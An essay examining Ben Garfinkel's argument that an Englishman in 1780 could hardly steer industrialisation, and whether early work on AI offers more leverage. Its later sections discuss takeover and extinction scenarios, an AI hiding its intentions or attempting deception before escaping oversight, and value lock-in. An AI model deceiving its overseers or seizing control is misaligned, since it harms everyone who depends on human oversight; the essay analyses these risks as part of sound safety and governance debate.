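# Ben Garfinkel's Industrial Revolution analogy and the case for early work on AI

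## What did Garfinkel ask about the Industrial Revolution, and why?

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, institutions and company decisions shape the effects of artificial intelligence. In 2018 he gave a talk at EA Global London on whether the case for working on AI was as strong as his audience thought. In a passage of only a few sentences, he asked them to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants the coming age of industry to turn out well for people alive today. He doubted that the man could have done much about it. The example separates two claims that people often conflate: that a technology will change the world, and that someone who works on it early can influence how.

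EA Global is a conference series for effective altruists, people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who think that effects on future generations, including very distant ones, should weigh heavily in decisions made now. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel described a community whose commitment to AI was still fairly small but growing. About 5% of the grants from Open Philanthropy, the leading funder in the area, went to risks from AI, and most people in community surveys did not rank AI as their top priority. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was presenting AI safety and governance as especially promising work, and quite a few people had changed careers or were considering it. He thought it was a good time to check whether the original reasons for focusing on AI still held.

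### The step he rejected

Garfinkel began with what he called the intuitive argument, that "AI is a big deal". It has three premises:

1. The future matters most. An effect that carries forward to later generations is likely to be more pressing, ethically, than one confined to today.
2. Technology will probably make the future very different from the present, just as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago.
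3. Among technologies, AI stands out as likely to make especially large changes.

The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to influence the future. Garfinkel more or less accepted all three premises. He thought it at least physically possible that machines would one day do everything people can do, and he was confident that a world with such machines would look very different from ours. But he objected to the inference, because knowing how much will change doesn't tell us how much of that change a particular person can direct. The wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity were all enormously important, yet he found it very hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development that would have been lasting and foreseeably good.

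Garfinkel therefore imagined an Englishman who wanted to "make this industry thing go well" in a way that would still benefit people today. He concluded that "it's really not clear you could have done all that much", which is a much weaker claim than that nothing was possible.

Garfinkel says the Englishman lacks leverage, which is the power to influence something that could go either way, so that the result lasts and is foreseeably good. A person could meet two of these three conditions and still lack leverage. Garfinkel said that long-term importance may be necessary for leverage but is certainly not sufficient.

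The first condition for influencing a transition is that its outcome is still open. Garfinkel's more extreme comparison was the Neolithic Revolution, the shift from hunting and gathering to farming that began around 10,000 BC. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2020, he explained why he thought that shift was close to inevitable. No central authority governed the many separate communities of the time, so once farming gave some groups an edge, the rest had to adopt it or lose influence. Farming spread even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred the older way of life. A person who campaigned against agriculture would not have stopped it.

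The result also has to last. Norms and institutions drift even when nobody is trying to change them, and they drifted more before writing existed. Garfinkel pointed out that a few religious and philosophical traditions have survived for a couple of thousand years, in altered form, but that any given one is unlikely to last that long.

The person also has to be able to tell beforehand which direction is good. If someone's choice had effects that lasted for centuries, but they could only have guessed whether those effects would help or harm, they had no reason to choose one way over the other.

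Leverage in this sense requires more than tractability, which is how far work on a problem can be expected to change its outcome. A landowner in 1780 could have fed a hungry village through a bad winter. That problem was tractable and well worth solving, but solving it gave him no foreseeable way to influence the twenty-first century.

### 1780, 1750 or the 1500s

The date varies between tellings. In the 2018 transcript it is 1780, both in the talk and in an audience question afterwards. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Garfinkel put the person in "1750 or something", trying to improve the world of the year 2000 or later. At least one retelling by someone else sets the scene in the 1500s.

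The earlier the person lives, the more time there is to act and the fewer signs there are of what is coming. In the Lempel interview, Garfinkel gave reasons for and against working on an issue early. Few people are thinking about the issue at that stage, and they may be able to frame it before it becomes politicised. But they may lack the concepts to say anything useful. An ancient Greek who noticed that certain eels give electric shocks probably wouldn't have influenced nineteenth-century electrification. Garfinkel was nearly as doubtful that someone working in computing in the 1950s or 1960s could have foreseeably influenced what governments, or companies like Google, decide about AI today.

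A sixteenth-century Englishman is too much like the Greek with the eel. It isn't surprising that he couldn't influence industrialisation, so his failure shows very little. The versions Garfinkel gave are harder to dismiss. In the 1750 version, he makes his own case harder by granting that the person knows industrialisation will be very important. That person knows the equivalent of the argument's third premise and still doesn't know what to do.

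### Pivotal and influential

Perhaps nothing in 1780 was open to change, or perhaps something was and the Englishman had no means of recognising it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes between pivotal and influential times in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, which depends on what the person knows. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the whole future of the human race but is in no position to know it. MacAskill says the hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

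The distinction between the two readings makes no practical difference to the Englishman himself, but it affects what lesson others can draw from him. If he lacked only knowledge, a better-informed person in his place might have had leverage.

MacAskill suggests that people who lack knowledge should consider handing their resources to people who will know more. Suppose you have a 60% chance of making the right decision about how to use some resources, and a successor would have an 80% chance. If the right decision is worth 1 unit of value and the wrong one is worth nothing, your expected value is 0.6 and your successor's is 0.8. You should therefore pass the resources on, and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do so. The same reasoning applies to new opportunities. If your best option today is worth 1, and a successor has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth only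 0.5, the successor's expected value is 1.25 and waiting is better. If the chance of finding the better option is only 10%, the successor's expected value is 0.65 and you should spend now.

His historical example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew spontaneously from piles of straw. He knew nothing of most of the risks that could have ended humanity, and could not have done anything about an asteroid even if he had known of the danger. He also thought that slavery was natural and that women and people of other races and religions had lesser moral standing. MacAskill regards this last point as the most important, because a bequest designed to improve the future by the standards of 1600 might have made it worse by ours. Money saved instead would have grown about 17,000-fold in 200 years at a 5% real return.

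MacAskill expects knowledge to keep improving, so he thinks our successors will probably be more influential than we are. He also argues that if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential people ever is one in a hundred million before you consider any evidence. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence favouring the claim by about ten million to one, whereas a decent randomised trial provides about three to one. It is debatable how much this should worry Garfinkel's audience, since they needed only enough influence to make the work worthwhile, not to be the most influential people ever. MacAskill answers that if some later time is better still, longtermists should be sending resources there. That works only if the resources can arrive before the outcome is settled.

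MacAskill also gives arguments that the present is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, so its population is small compared with that of a possible interstellar civilisation, and one group can reach nearly everybody. Growth is also unusually fast, and it can't continue: at 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. A period of rapid invention is more likely than a slow one to contain the invention that settles the future. MacAskill calls this the strongest of these arguments, though he notes that it doesn't favour this century over others in the next few thousand years. He also thinks long projects are easier to run in a stable world. Rapid invention makes a pivotal time more likely, but it doesn't help anyone see how to influence the outcome for the better.

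### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the three tests combine. Let the stakes be 1,000,000 units of value, and let a person's work have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome. If the outcome does change, there is a 10% chance that the change lasts. If it lasts, there is a 55% chance that it is for the better and a 45% chance that it is equally large but for the worse. The expected value is then

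1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% × (55% − 45%) = 1.

A million units of importance are now just one unit of expected good. The table holds the chances of changing the outcome and of lasting fixed, and varies the rest.

| Stakes | Better / worse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 55% / 45% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 50.5% / 49.5% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 45% / 55% | −10 |

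*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a broadly friendly reply on LessWrong, treats part of the talk as a fairly general case against trying to affect the far future. It objects that the size of the impact and our uncertainty about its direction "mostly cancel each other out", so guesses are often still worth acting on. It adds that Garfinkel basically acknowledges this.

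The third row supports the objection. If the stakes are ten times larger, a person needs only a tenth of the edge, but he still needs some edge. At exactly even odds the expected benefit is zero whatever the stakes, and if his guess is worse than even, larger stakes increase the expected harm. The odds are rarely exactly even, but the Englishman doesn't know which row he is in, because hardly anyone can tell 50.5% from 49.5% when looking two centuries ahead.

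That makes finding out valuable in its own right. If research raised the 55% in the first row to 65%, the expected value would go from 1 to 3. Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He suggested that work on the case for prioritising AI might be especially high-impact, since it could affect where the community put its money and people for years.

### What he concluded about AI

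Garfinkel set aside the general argument and then looked at three more specific ones. AI might make war between great powers more likely, decisions about AI might become fixed for a very long time (though he doubted this would happen soon), or advanced systems might cause accidents bad enough to derail civilisation.

Garfinkel found the worry about war plausible and badly under-researched. He also argued, while admitting the point was somewhat callous, that a mid-sized war by historical standards might have little effect on the very long run. He complained that the published case for worrying about accidents rested mostly on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and relied heavily on thought experiments. In the best known of these, a factory owner tells an AI to maximise paperclip production and it takes over the world's resources to do so. In such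 stories, a system usually becomes very capable before it receives a goal. Garfinkel observed that in machine learning, developers instead give feedback on a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable.

Garfinkel thought neither his objections nor the published arguments for working on AI were decisive. He was still "actually fairly optimistic" about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, but AI at least had plausible paths to one, which put it "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". He also considered it extraordinarily neglected, since by his count fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on technical safety or governance with the very long term in view. He said there was a clearer minimum case for working on nuclear war and pandemics, but that AI was probably or possibly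 still the most promising cause.

In the July 2020 thread, a reader asked Garfinkel for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, within the next century. He put it at 0.1% to 1%, which he knew was on the low side for people in the field but called "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". The state of the arguments bothered him, though. In the Lempel interview, he said that the newer and better ones consisted largely of a couple of recent blog posts, and that if the whole case depended on those, he would not be comfortable urging people to give millions or change careers.

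His estimate of the risk of catastrophe from unsafe AI systems has since gone up. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a May 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he put the risk for this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, but warned that he had no solid method behind the figure. By then he was running GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He is now its executive director, and he wrote in its 2025 annual report that its work "has never been more important". In the interview he still used the analogy, saying that people living through the Industrial and Neolithic Revolutions probably couldn't have done much about the most lasting effects, and that the same might be true of several risks from AI. He gave some of those risks, such as automation weakening democracy, a more than 10% chance, well above his figure for unsafe systems. He still put unsafe systems first,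 because he could at least describe a scenario in which more safety work and less of a rush to release made the difference.

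## Could anyone in eighteenth-century Britain have steered industrialisation?

In a 2020 interview, Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours asked Garfinkel what an effective altruist living through the Industrial Revolution would have tried to do. Garfinkel said he hadn't thought much about it, but suggested two possibilities. Industrialisation changed which countries dominated the world, so the person might have decided which country ought to lead and helped technology reach it sooner. Or they might have tried to speed up economic growth by developing or spreading inventions, since some people argue that faster growth is good for the long run.

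Garfinkel doubted that industrialising first gave England a lasting advantage. It became extremely dominant, but 200 years later its position had "faded back quite a bit". He also wasn't sure that any individual, or even a large organisation, could have made much difference, because the institutions of the time might have been very hard to change.

Other effective altruists have wondered what it would have meant, in 1720, to "align" the industrial revolution of 1760 to 1820 so that it benefited humanity. Someone in 1720 could have seen a few steam engines pumping water out of mines, but no cotton mills or railways. By the 1780s there was much more to see, and some people did try to change the course of events. The campaign against the slave trade is the best example of lasting influence among these efforts, though it changed what people would tolerate and did little to change the machines.

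### Spreading inventions

Anyone who spread inventions was speeding up an industrialisation that was already hard to stop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, note in *The future of AI is already written* that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but that smugglers still got the designs to Europe and the United States. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at a Derbyshire cotton mill, had already emigrated to America in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machinery there from memory. He surely affected when and where Americans began to spin cotton by machine. It's much less clear that he affected America in the year 2000, since somebody else would probably have introduced the machines within a few years.

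If someone had nevertheless brought industrialisation forward by a year everywhere, and incomes grew at 2% a year, people at any later date would be about 2% richer as a result. Across billions of people that would do a great deal of good, but only if the head start lasted. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, the founding director of GovAI, who now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to doubt that it would. The Second World War devastated Germany and Japan, but by his account both rebounded within a decade and returned to their prewar growth paths. If economies can recover from a shock that large, the gain from a small head start might also fade.

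On the other side, Garfinkel told Lempel about the economist Michael Kremer's theory that larger populations produce more ideas, which raise productivity and so support a larger population. If that feedback were strong, an early boost would compound instead of fading. But Garfinkel added that many economic historians were sceptical of the theory.

Even a lasting head start might not have been good. Faster industrialisation would have brought forward vaccines and anaesthetics, but also machine guns and heavy coal use. A person in 1780 could reasonably have guessed that people would be better off less poor, but he couldn't have foreseen most of what he was speeding up. Choosing which country should lead would have taken even more foresight, because it required predicting how that country would behave after a century of power.

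### The campaign against the slave trade

For most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade accepted it as normal. In the late 1780s, a small group in London began to campaign against it. Within a few years, Parliament was receiving large numbers of petitions, and people across the country were refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

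MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy explains that MacAskill sees the period as "a moment of plasticity", when values were in flux and people's choices could have sent history in several directions. Wyman-McCarthy adds that nearly all scholars of abolition now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

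MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University. In Brown's account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue because each side found it useful to accuse the other of hypocrisy. Losing the colonies then led some of the British elite to ask what was wrong with their empire. Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers who wanted a firmer identity for their denomination, found that abolition served those aims too. But somebody still had to start a movement. Brown began his research determined not to write another story about heroes, but he came to think Thomas Clarkson was essential, because Clarkson was the first to want a national public campaign against the slave trade and worked on almost nothing else until 1807.

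Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely". People had long objected to particular practices, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans, but he knows of no earlier movement to abolish slavery itself. He also knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

The main rival explanation is economic. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. Research in the 1970s undermined the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Wyman-McCarthy says the claim about free-market ideas has held up better. Brown thinks the link between abolition and industrialisation is still unsettled and that a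 new generation of scholars should revisit it. But he gives no weight to the theory that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated, because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

Brown thinks the most unlikely step was the start of the abolitionist movement. Once it existed, its supporters lobbied for about 50 years and could wait for a favourable Parliament. They got one in 1806, when a new ministry happened to include several opponents of the slave trade, and again after the electoral reform of 1832. Neither change came about because of slavery. So someone who helped found the campaign in the 1780s probably had far more influence than someone equally dedicated who joined in 1820.

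The campaigners also needed less foresight than someone trying to choose the best industrial power. The slave trade was killing people at the time, so Clarkson could know that he should oppose it without predicting the twenty-first century.

It is harder to say whether he changed the twenty-first century. Brown argues that, without abolition, slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century. If that's all the campaign prevented, sparing several generations from slavery was more than enough to justify it. But Garfinkel was asking about benefits to people alive today, which would require either that slavery would otherwise have survived until now or that the campaign had other lasting effects. Brown suggests that the women's rights movement was one such effect, since it came directly out of antislavery, though he thinks there would have been some movement towards equality anyway.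 MacAskill's case for very long-term influence therefore needs more than the claim that abolition wasn't inevitable in 1807 or 1833.

Abolition is still good evidence that a few people in this period could have a lasting moral influence, but that is different from steering industrial technology. After 1833, British mills kept spinning cotton grown by enslaved people in the American South.

### Animals and factory workers

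Some of the same people also worked to protect animals, with lasting results. A bill against bull-baiting failed in 1800. In 1822 Parliament passed a law against cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep, and two years later William Wilberforce, the leading abolitionist in Parliament, helped found what is now the RSPCA. Parliament banned cockfighting in England and Wales in 1835. The RSPCA still exists, and cockfighting is still illegal.

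But its founders could only act on the cruelty they could see. The number of horses in Britain began to fall only in the early twentieth century, though a clever forecaster in 1800 might have reasoned that steam engines would soon replace working horses. Trains did replace horses on the long coach routes, but they also brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way.

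He would have had even less chance of foreseeing factory farming, which was almost 150 years away and depended on antibiotics and vitamins that nobody had yet discovered. The law of 1822 didn't cover poultry, and chickens now make up most of the land animals on factory farms. Someone who cared about animals in 1800 had good reason to oppose cockfighting, but couldn't have known that farming chickens for cheap meat would become the largest problem.

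Laws on unions and factory work come closer to steering industrialisation, because they changed who suffered from it. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800 and lifted the ban in 1824. In 1833 it stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine, and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. People fought over these laws for decades, so at least their timing could have been different. Reformers could also see that young children were better off outside the mills.

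It's harder to know what would have happened without the reformers. Prussia restricted child labour in factories in 1839 and France did so in 1841. If those governments were copying Britain, the British reformers had influence well beyond their own country. If they were responding to similar conditions, Britain would probably have passed such laws eventually anyway. Many mill owners objected that if they cut hours, foreign competitors would take their trade, an objection that applies to far more than child labour.

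### Competition and drift

Competition of this kind is the first of two mechanisms Garfinkel used to explain why nobody could have steered the Neolithic Revolution. An agreement to keep hunting and gathering wouldn't have helped, because the groups had little power to coerce one another or make promises that others could trust.

A small example shows how little persuasion achieves in these conditions. Suppose 1% of the people in a region are farmers, and their numbers grow half a percentage point a year faster than the foragers'. Farmers make up about 60% of the population after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 2,000. If a campaigner persuaded half of the farmers to go back to foraging at the start, the other half would still grow faster, so this would delay the takeover by only about 140 years. To stop it, the campaigner would have to persuade every group and keep them all persuaded.

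Garfinkel's second mechanism is the drift of norms and institutions. If an institution has a 95% chance of surviving each generation of 25 years, it has a 60% chance of surviving for 250 years and less than a 2% chance of surviving for 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why drift was a much greater obstacle to lasting influence in the Neolithic Revolution than in the Industrial Revolution. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted to help people today needed his work to last for nearly ten generations, which is difficult but not extraordinary. Garfinkel gives the example of the United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, which still shapes American politics and has served as a model for other countries. Competition was a more serious obstacle for the Englishman than drift.

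Dafoe's academic work on technological determinism centres on competition. Technological determinism is the view that forces beyond individual control set the course of technology and much of its social effect. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject that view. When they study how people developed a particular machine, they find arguments, dead ends and choices. Dafoe thinks both sides describe something real at different scales. Studies of particular machines can reveal the choices people made but miss larger forces such as competition.

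In his analogy, military and economic competition plays the role of the moon. Dafoe responded to an older saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it. The group then comes under pressure to adopt the technology or lose resources to that rival. This can happen without a war, because people foresee the danger and adapt beforehand.

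His main example is Japan, where the government of the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Japan fell a long way behind, though Dafoe goes too far in saying that it lost the technology, since lords and farmers kept some matchlocks. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop firing, and promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West, and within decades Japan was a major military power.

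Dafoe chose this case because it is unusually clear, so it is better evidence that competition can override a society's choice than that it usually does. The case also shows how long such a choice can last, since Japan kept to its own for about two centuries, nearly as long as Garfinkel's Englishman needed. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, suggested that Japan could do this only because it was an island and hard to invade.

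Britain was an island too, and by the early nineteenth century it had the strongest navy in the world. That may help explain why abolition survived competition. A country that gives up a profitable trade normally leaves the profits to its rivals, but the Royal Navy spent decades suppressing other nations' slave trading too.

### Where choice remains

Dafoe still wants people to try, but to put their effort where its effects will last rather than where the system will cancel it out. He thinks a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of the few people who make decisions in a crisis. He also thinks it's worth stopping to consider the alternatives before making a very large investment, because changing course afterwards is hard. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, for example, going back to dense ones was difficult. But he suspects that people often exaggerate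 this difficulty, and that the technology that won would usually have won anyway.

Another option is to develop a safety technology early. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could in principle have invented before the car. He considers the idea important but hard to put into practice, because it requires finding a path that is technically possible and that others aren't already taking, and then predicting where it will lead.

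The nearest equivalent in industrial Britain may be the miner's safety lamp, which gave light without igniting the gas underground. Humphry Davy, George Stephenson and William Clanny each designed one between 1812 and 1815. Their work was useful, but if any one of them had done something else, miners would probably have had a safety lamp at about the same time.

Barnett and colleagues take coincidences like this as evidence for a much stronger determinism than Dafoe's. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that attempts to prevent this only cause delay. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies, after more than 10,000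 years of separate development. They conclude that AI will inevitably automate all human work, so the only choice is whether to speed this up. That conclusion suits Mechanize, whose business is automating work, but this doesn't make it false.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that societies often fail to adopt technologies within their reach. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. He also argues that people have deliberately steered technology. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported them until they could.

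The wheel is a good counterexample to the claim that every society finds the same solutions. Renewable energy is a weaker one, because Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can restrict a technology when it has a close substitute. They say the United States could nearly end nuclear power because it had close substitutes, while many countries kept building nuclear weapons, which had none. But Drago can reply that fossil fuels had no close substitute until people deliberately paid to create one, which would make whether a technology can be replaced partly a matter of choice.

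Using coal was much less a matter of choice in 1780. Coal did have a rival, since water drove most of the early cotton mills, and a wealthy Englishman could have paid for better waterwheels. But he would have had no particular reason to, because nobody yet knew that burning coal could warm the climate.

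## Does AI give early actors more leverage than steam did?

After Garfinkel's 2018 talk, an audience member objected that AI is a problem-solving machine and so differs in kind from a steam engine. Garfinkel partly agreed. He and his readers have suggested several differences that could give people today more leverage than the Englishman had. Most of them depend on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

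### Accidents

One reader who commented on Garfinkel's talk thought AI differed from steam mainly because there is a serious chance that an AI accident "will kill us all". The reader knew of only two other risks on that scale, nuclear war and pandemics, and thought that safety research and policies against arms races could reduce the risk from AI. Industrialisation eventually made nuclear weapons possible, but nobody in 1780 could have prepared for them.

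Extinction passes two of the three tests for leverage almost by definition, since it lasts and is foreseeably bad. In the earlier worked example, raising the chance that a change lasts from 10% to 100% increases the expected value from 1 unit to 10. If the person's work is also 75% likely to help and 25% likely to do equal harm, the expected value rises to 50.

But the example also gives one person a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome. In 2020 Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% to 1%. To lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, one person would have to remove between a hundredth and a tenth of it, which is a lot. At 3%, which is closer to his 2023 estimate, they would have to remove a three-hundredth.

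Garfinkel replied in 2018 that the published accident scenarios were hard to match to real AI development. They usually involved one system making a massive jump in ability, which he saw little reason to expect. They also assumed that human preferences were too subtle for a machine to learn, yet developers could already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to say exactly how to do either.

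The reader answered that in the classic texts the jump to superintelligence comes from an AI doing AI research, so the system is already pursuing goals before the jump. An accident is possible whether the goals or the superintelligence come first. The correction seems fair, but the order still affects how likely an accident is. If the goals come first, people can test the system before it can escape or hide its intentions.

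In the July 2020 thread, Garfinkel gave the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. He argued that its developers would notice the mistake long before the robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it could use a door knob. Accidental extinction would require a promising training method to produce murderous systems and nobody to have noticed serious problems with the method beforehand, and he doubted both. His questioner, Elliot, objected that a system might seem safe until it became the most powerful agent on Earth, because no training environment resembles that situation. Garfinkel expected some failed or harmless attempts at deception to come first, but he said this depended on progress being fairly continuous.

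### Design choices

Another reader of the talk pointed out that there are many ways to build AI, whereas a triangular wheel wouldn't have worked. Switching between them might be costly, so the kind of AI that becomes dominant need not be the most effective. The reader concluded that what people do now could, at least in principle, influence what future systems look like.

The steam age had choices like this too. George Stephenson laid his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from colliery wagonways. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose about 7 feet for the Great Western Railway because he thought trains would run faster and more steadily. In 1846 Parliament sided with the narrower gauge, which most existing track already used. More than half the world's railways use it today. The choice could have gone either way, and it has lasted nearly two centuries, but it's hard to argue that the world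 would now be much better or worse with Brunel's gauge.

An early choice about AI would have to matter more than that. It might determine, for example, whether people can inspect a system's reasoning or reliably shut it down. If a safer design had few drawbacks, it could become and remain the standard. If it made systems noticeably less capable, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes would discourage its use.

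### Handing over control

Garfinkel thought the strongest reason to treat AI differently from steam was that people might keep turning decisions over to machines until they had almost no control and couldn't get it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long time span. But he didn't expect an irreversible turning point soon unless things went quite wrong or happened in surprising ways. If handing over control took a thousand years, he was "not that optimistic" that people could do much about it by working on AI today.

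He wasn't confident about this. In the same session, he rejected the argument that AI is too far away to be worth working on, because nobody can be sure how far away it is.

Early influence is much more likely to survive a short wait than a long one. The hypothetical institution described earlier, with a 95% chance of surviving each 25-year generation, has about a 13% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the hand-off comes in 25 years, the institution has a 95% chance of surviving until then, and the machines might afterward preserve whatever arrangement they inherit. Someone working on AI today might therefore need their influence to last for decades, rather than the more than two centuries the Englishman needed.

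This assumes that the machines would preserve it so that later generations couldn't easily undo it, which is called lock-in. In 2018 Garfinkel thought the case for lock-in was difficult to make. A few major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he could find few other examples that had lasted even for hundreds, and fewer still where people could have predicted what would be good. It's also hard to know which part of the world to fix in place while everything around it changes.

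By 2020 Garfinkel had described two ways in which AI might be an exception. If progress were sudden and centralised, one political community might become far more powerful than the rest, and competition would no longer decide what survived. Values and institutions might also be more stable in a world that ran mostly on AI, especially if people eventually stepped almost completely out of the loop. A group with disproportionate influence over the AI systems might then have "a ton of influence over the long-run future".

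A commenter on the talk didn't see how AI would lock in values any more than human brains already do. One answer is that people die and their children disagree with them, whereas an operator can copy a program exactly and check each copy against the original. A regime that relied on such programs wouldn't have to persuade each new generation of officials. But if competition continued, a stronger rival could still overthrow the regime, however stable its values were.

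Being able to lock in values also doesn't help anyone judge which values are good. MacAskill's well-educated European in 1600 might have locked in slavery. The Englishman's mistakes would probably have faded, but someone who can fix values permanently has much more reason to worry about being wrong. People working early might therefore aim, more modestly, to stop anyone from locking in anything too soon.

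### The speed of takeoff

In the July 2020 thread, Elliot first asked whether the goodness of the analogy is "roughly proportional to how slow our AI takeoff is". If the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have had a huge impact on the future. Garfinkel replied, "I agree with this." So the analogy can't show that early work on AI lacks leverage without evidence that AI will develop at something like the pace of steam.

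The number of groups with the most capable systems also matters. If takeoff lasts for decades and many companies and countries keep up with one another, AI will be much like steam. Developers will learn from small failures, and people who can see the systems they are trying to fix will do most of the useful safety work. Competitors will abandon any precaution that puts them at a serious disadvantage. A researcher who started decades earlier might have trained some of the people doing the safety work, but probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

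If takeoff lasts only a year or two but several groups stay close in capability, they would still compete and would have much less time to learn. People would have to rely largely on the safety methods, trained staff and agreements they already had. Early work would count for more, especially if it produced a safety method cheap enough for every competitor to adopt. Having several AGIs wouldn't be a safeguard in itself. Garfinkel said he wouldn't count on dangerous systems to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out.

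A fast takeoff could also leave one group far ahead. A developer six months behind the leader has about 70% of the leader's ability if the ability of AI systems doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month. Garfinkel agreed that smoother progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one to do so.

The analogy is weakest in this last case, because neither competition nor drift would undo what the leading group did. But most of the leverage would belong to the people who run that group, work for it or regulate it. Someone trying to help 30 years in advance would have to guess which group would lead, or develop ideas that any leading group would use.

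### The evidence in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

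The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

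Rapid progress isn't yet a fast takeoff. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this, although Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

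Data published by OpenAI also show a speed-up. The company tested 13 of its models on how well they predicted material from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is one measure from one company, and it doesn't show how much of the change was due to AI.

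METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast doesn't independently confirm METR's report, which was their biggest source of evidence.

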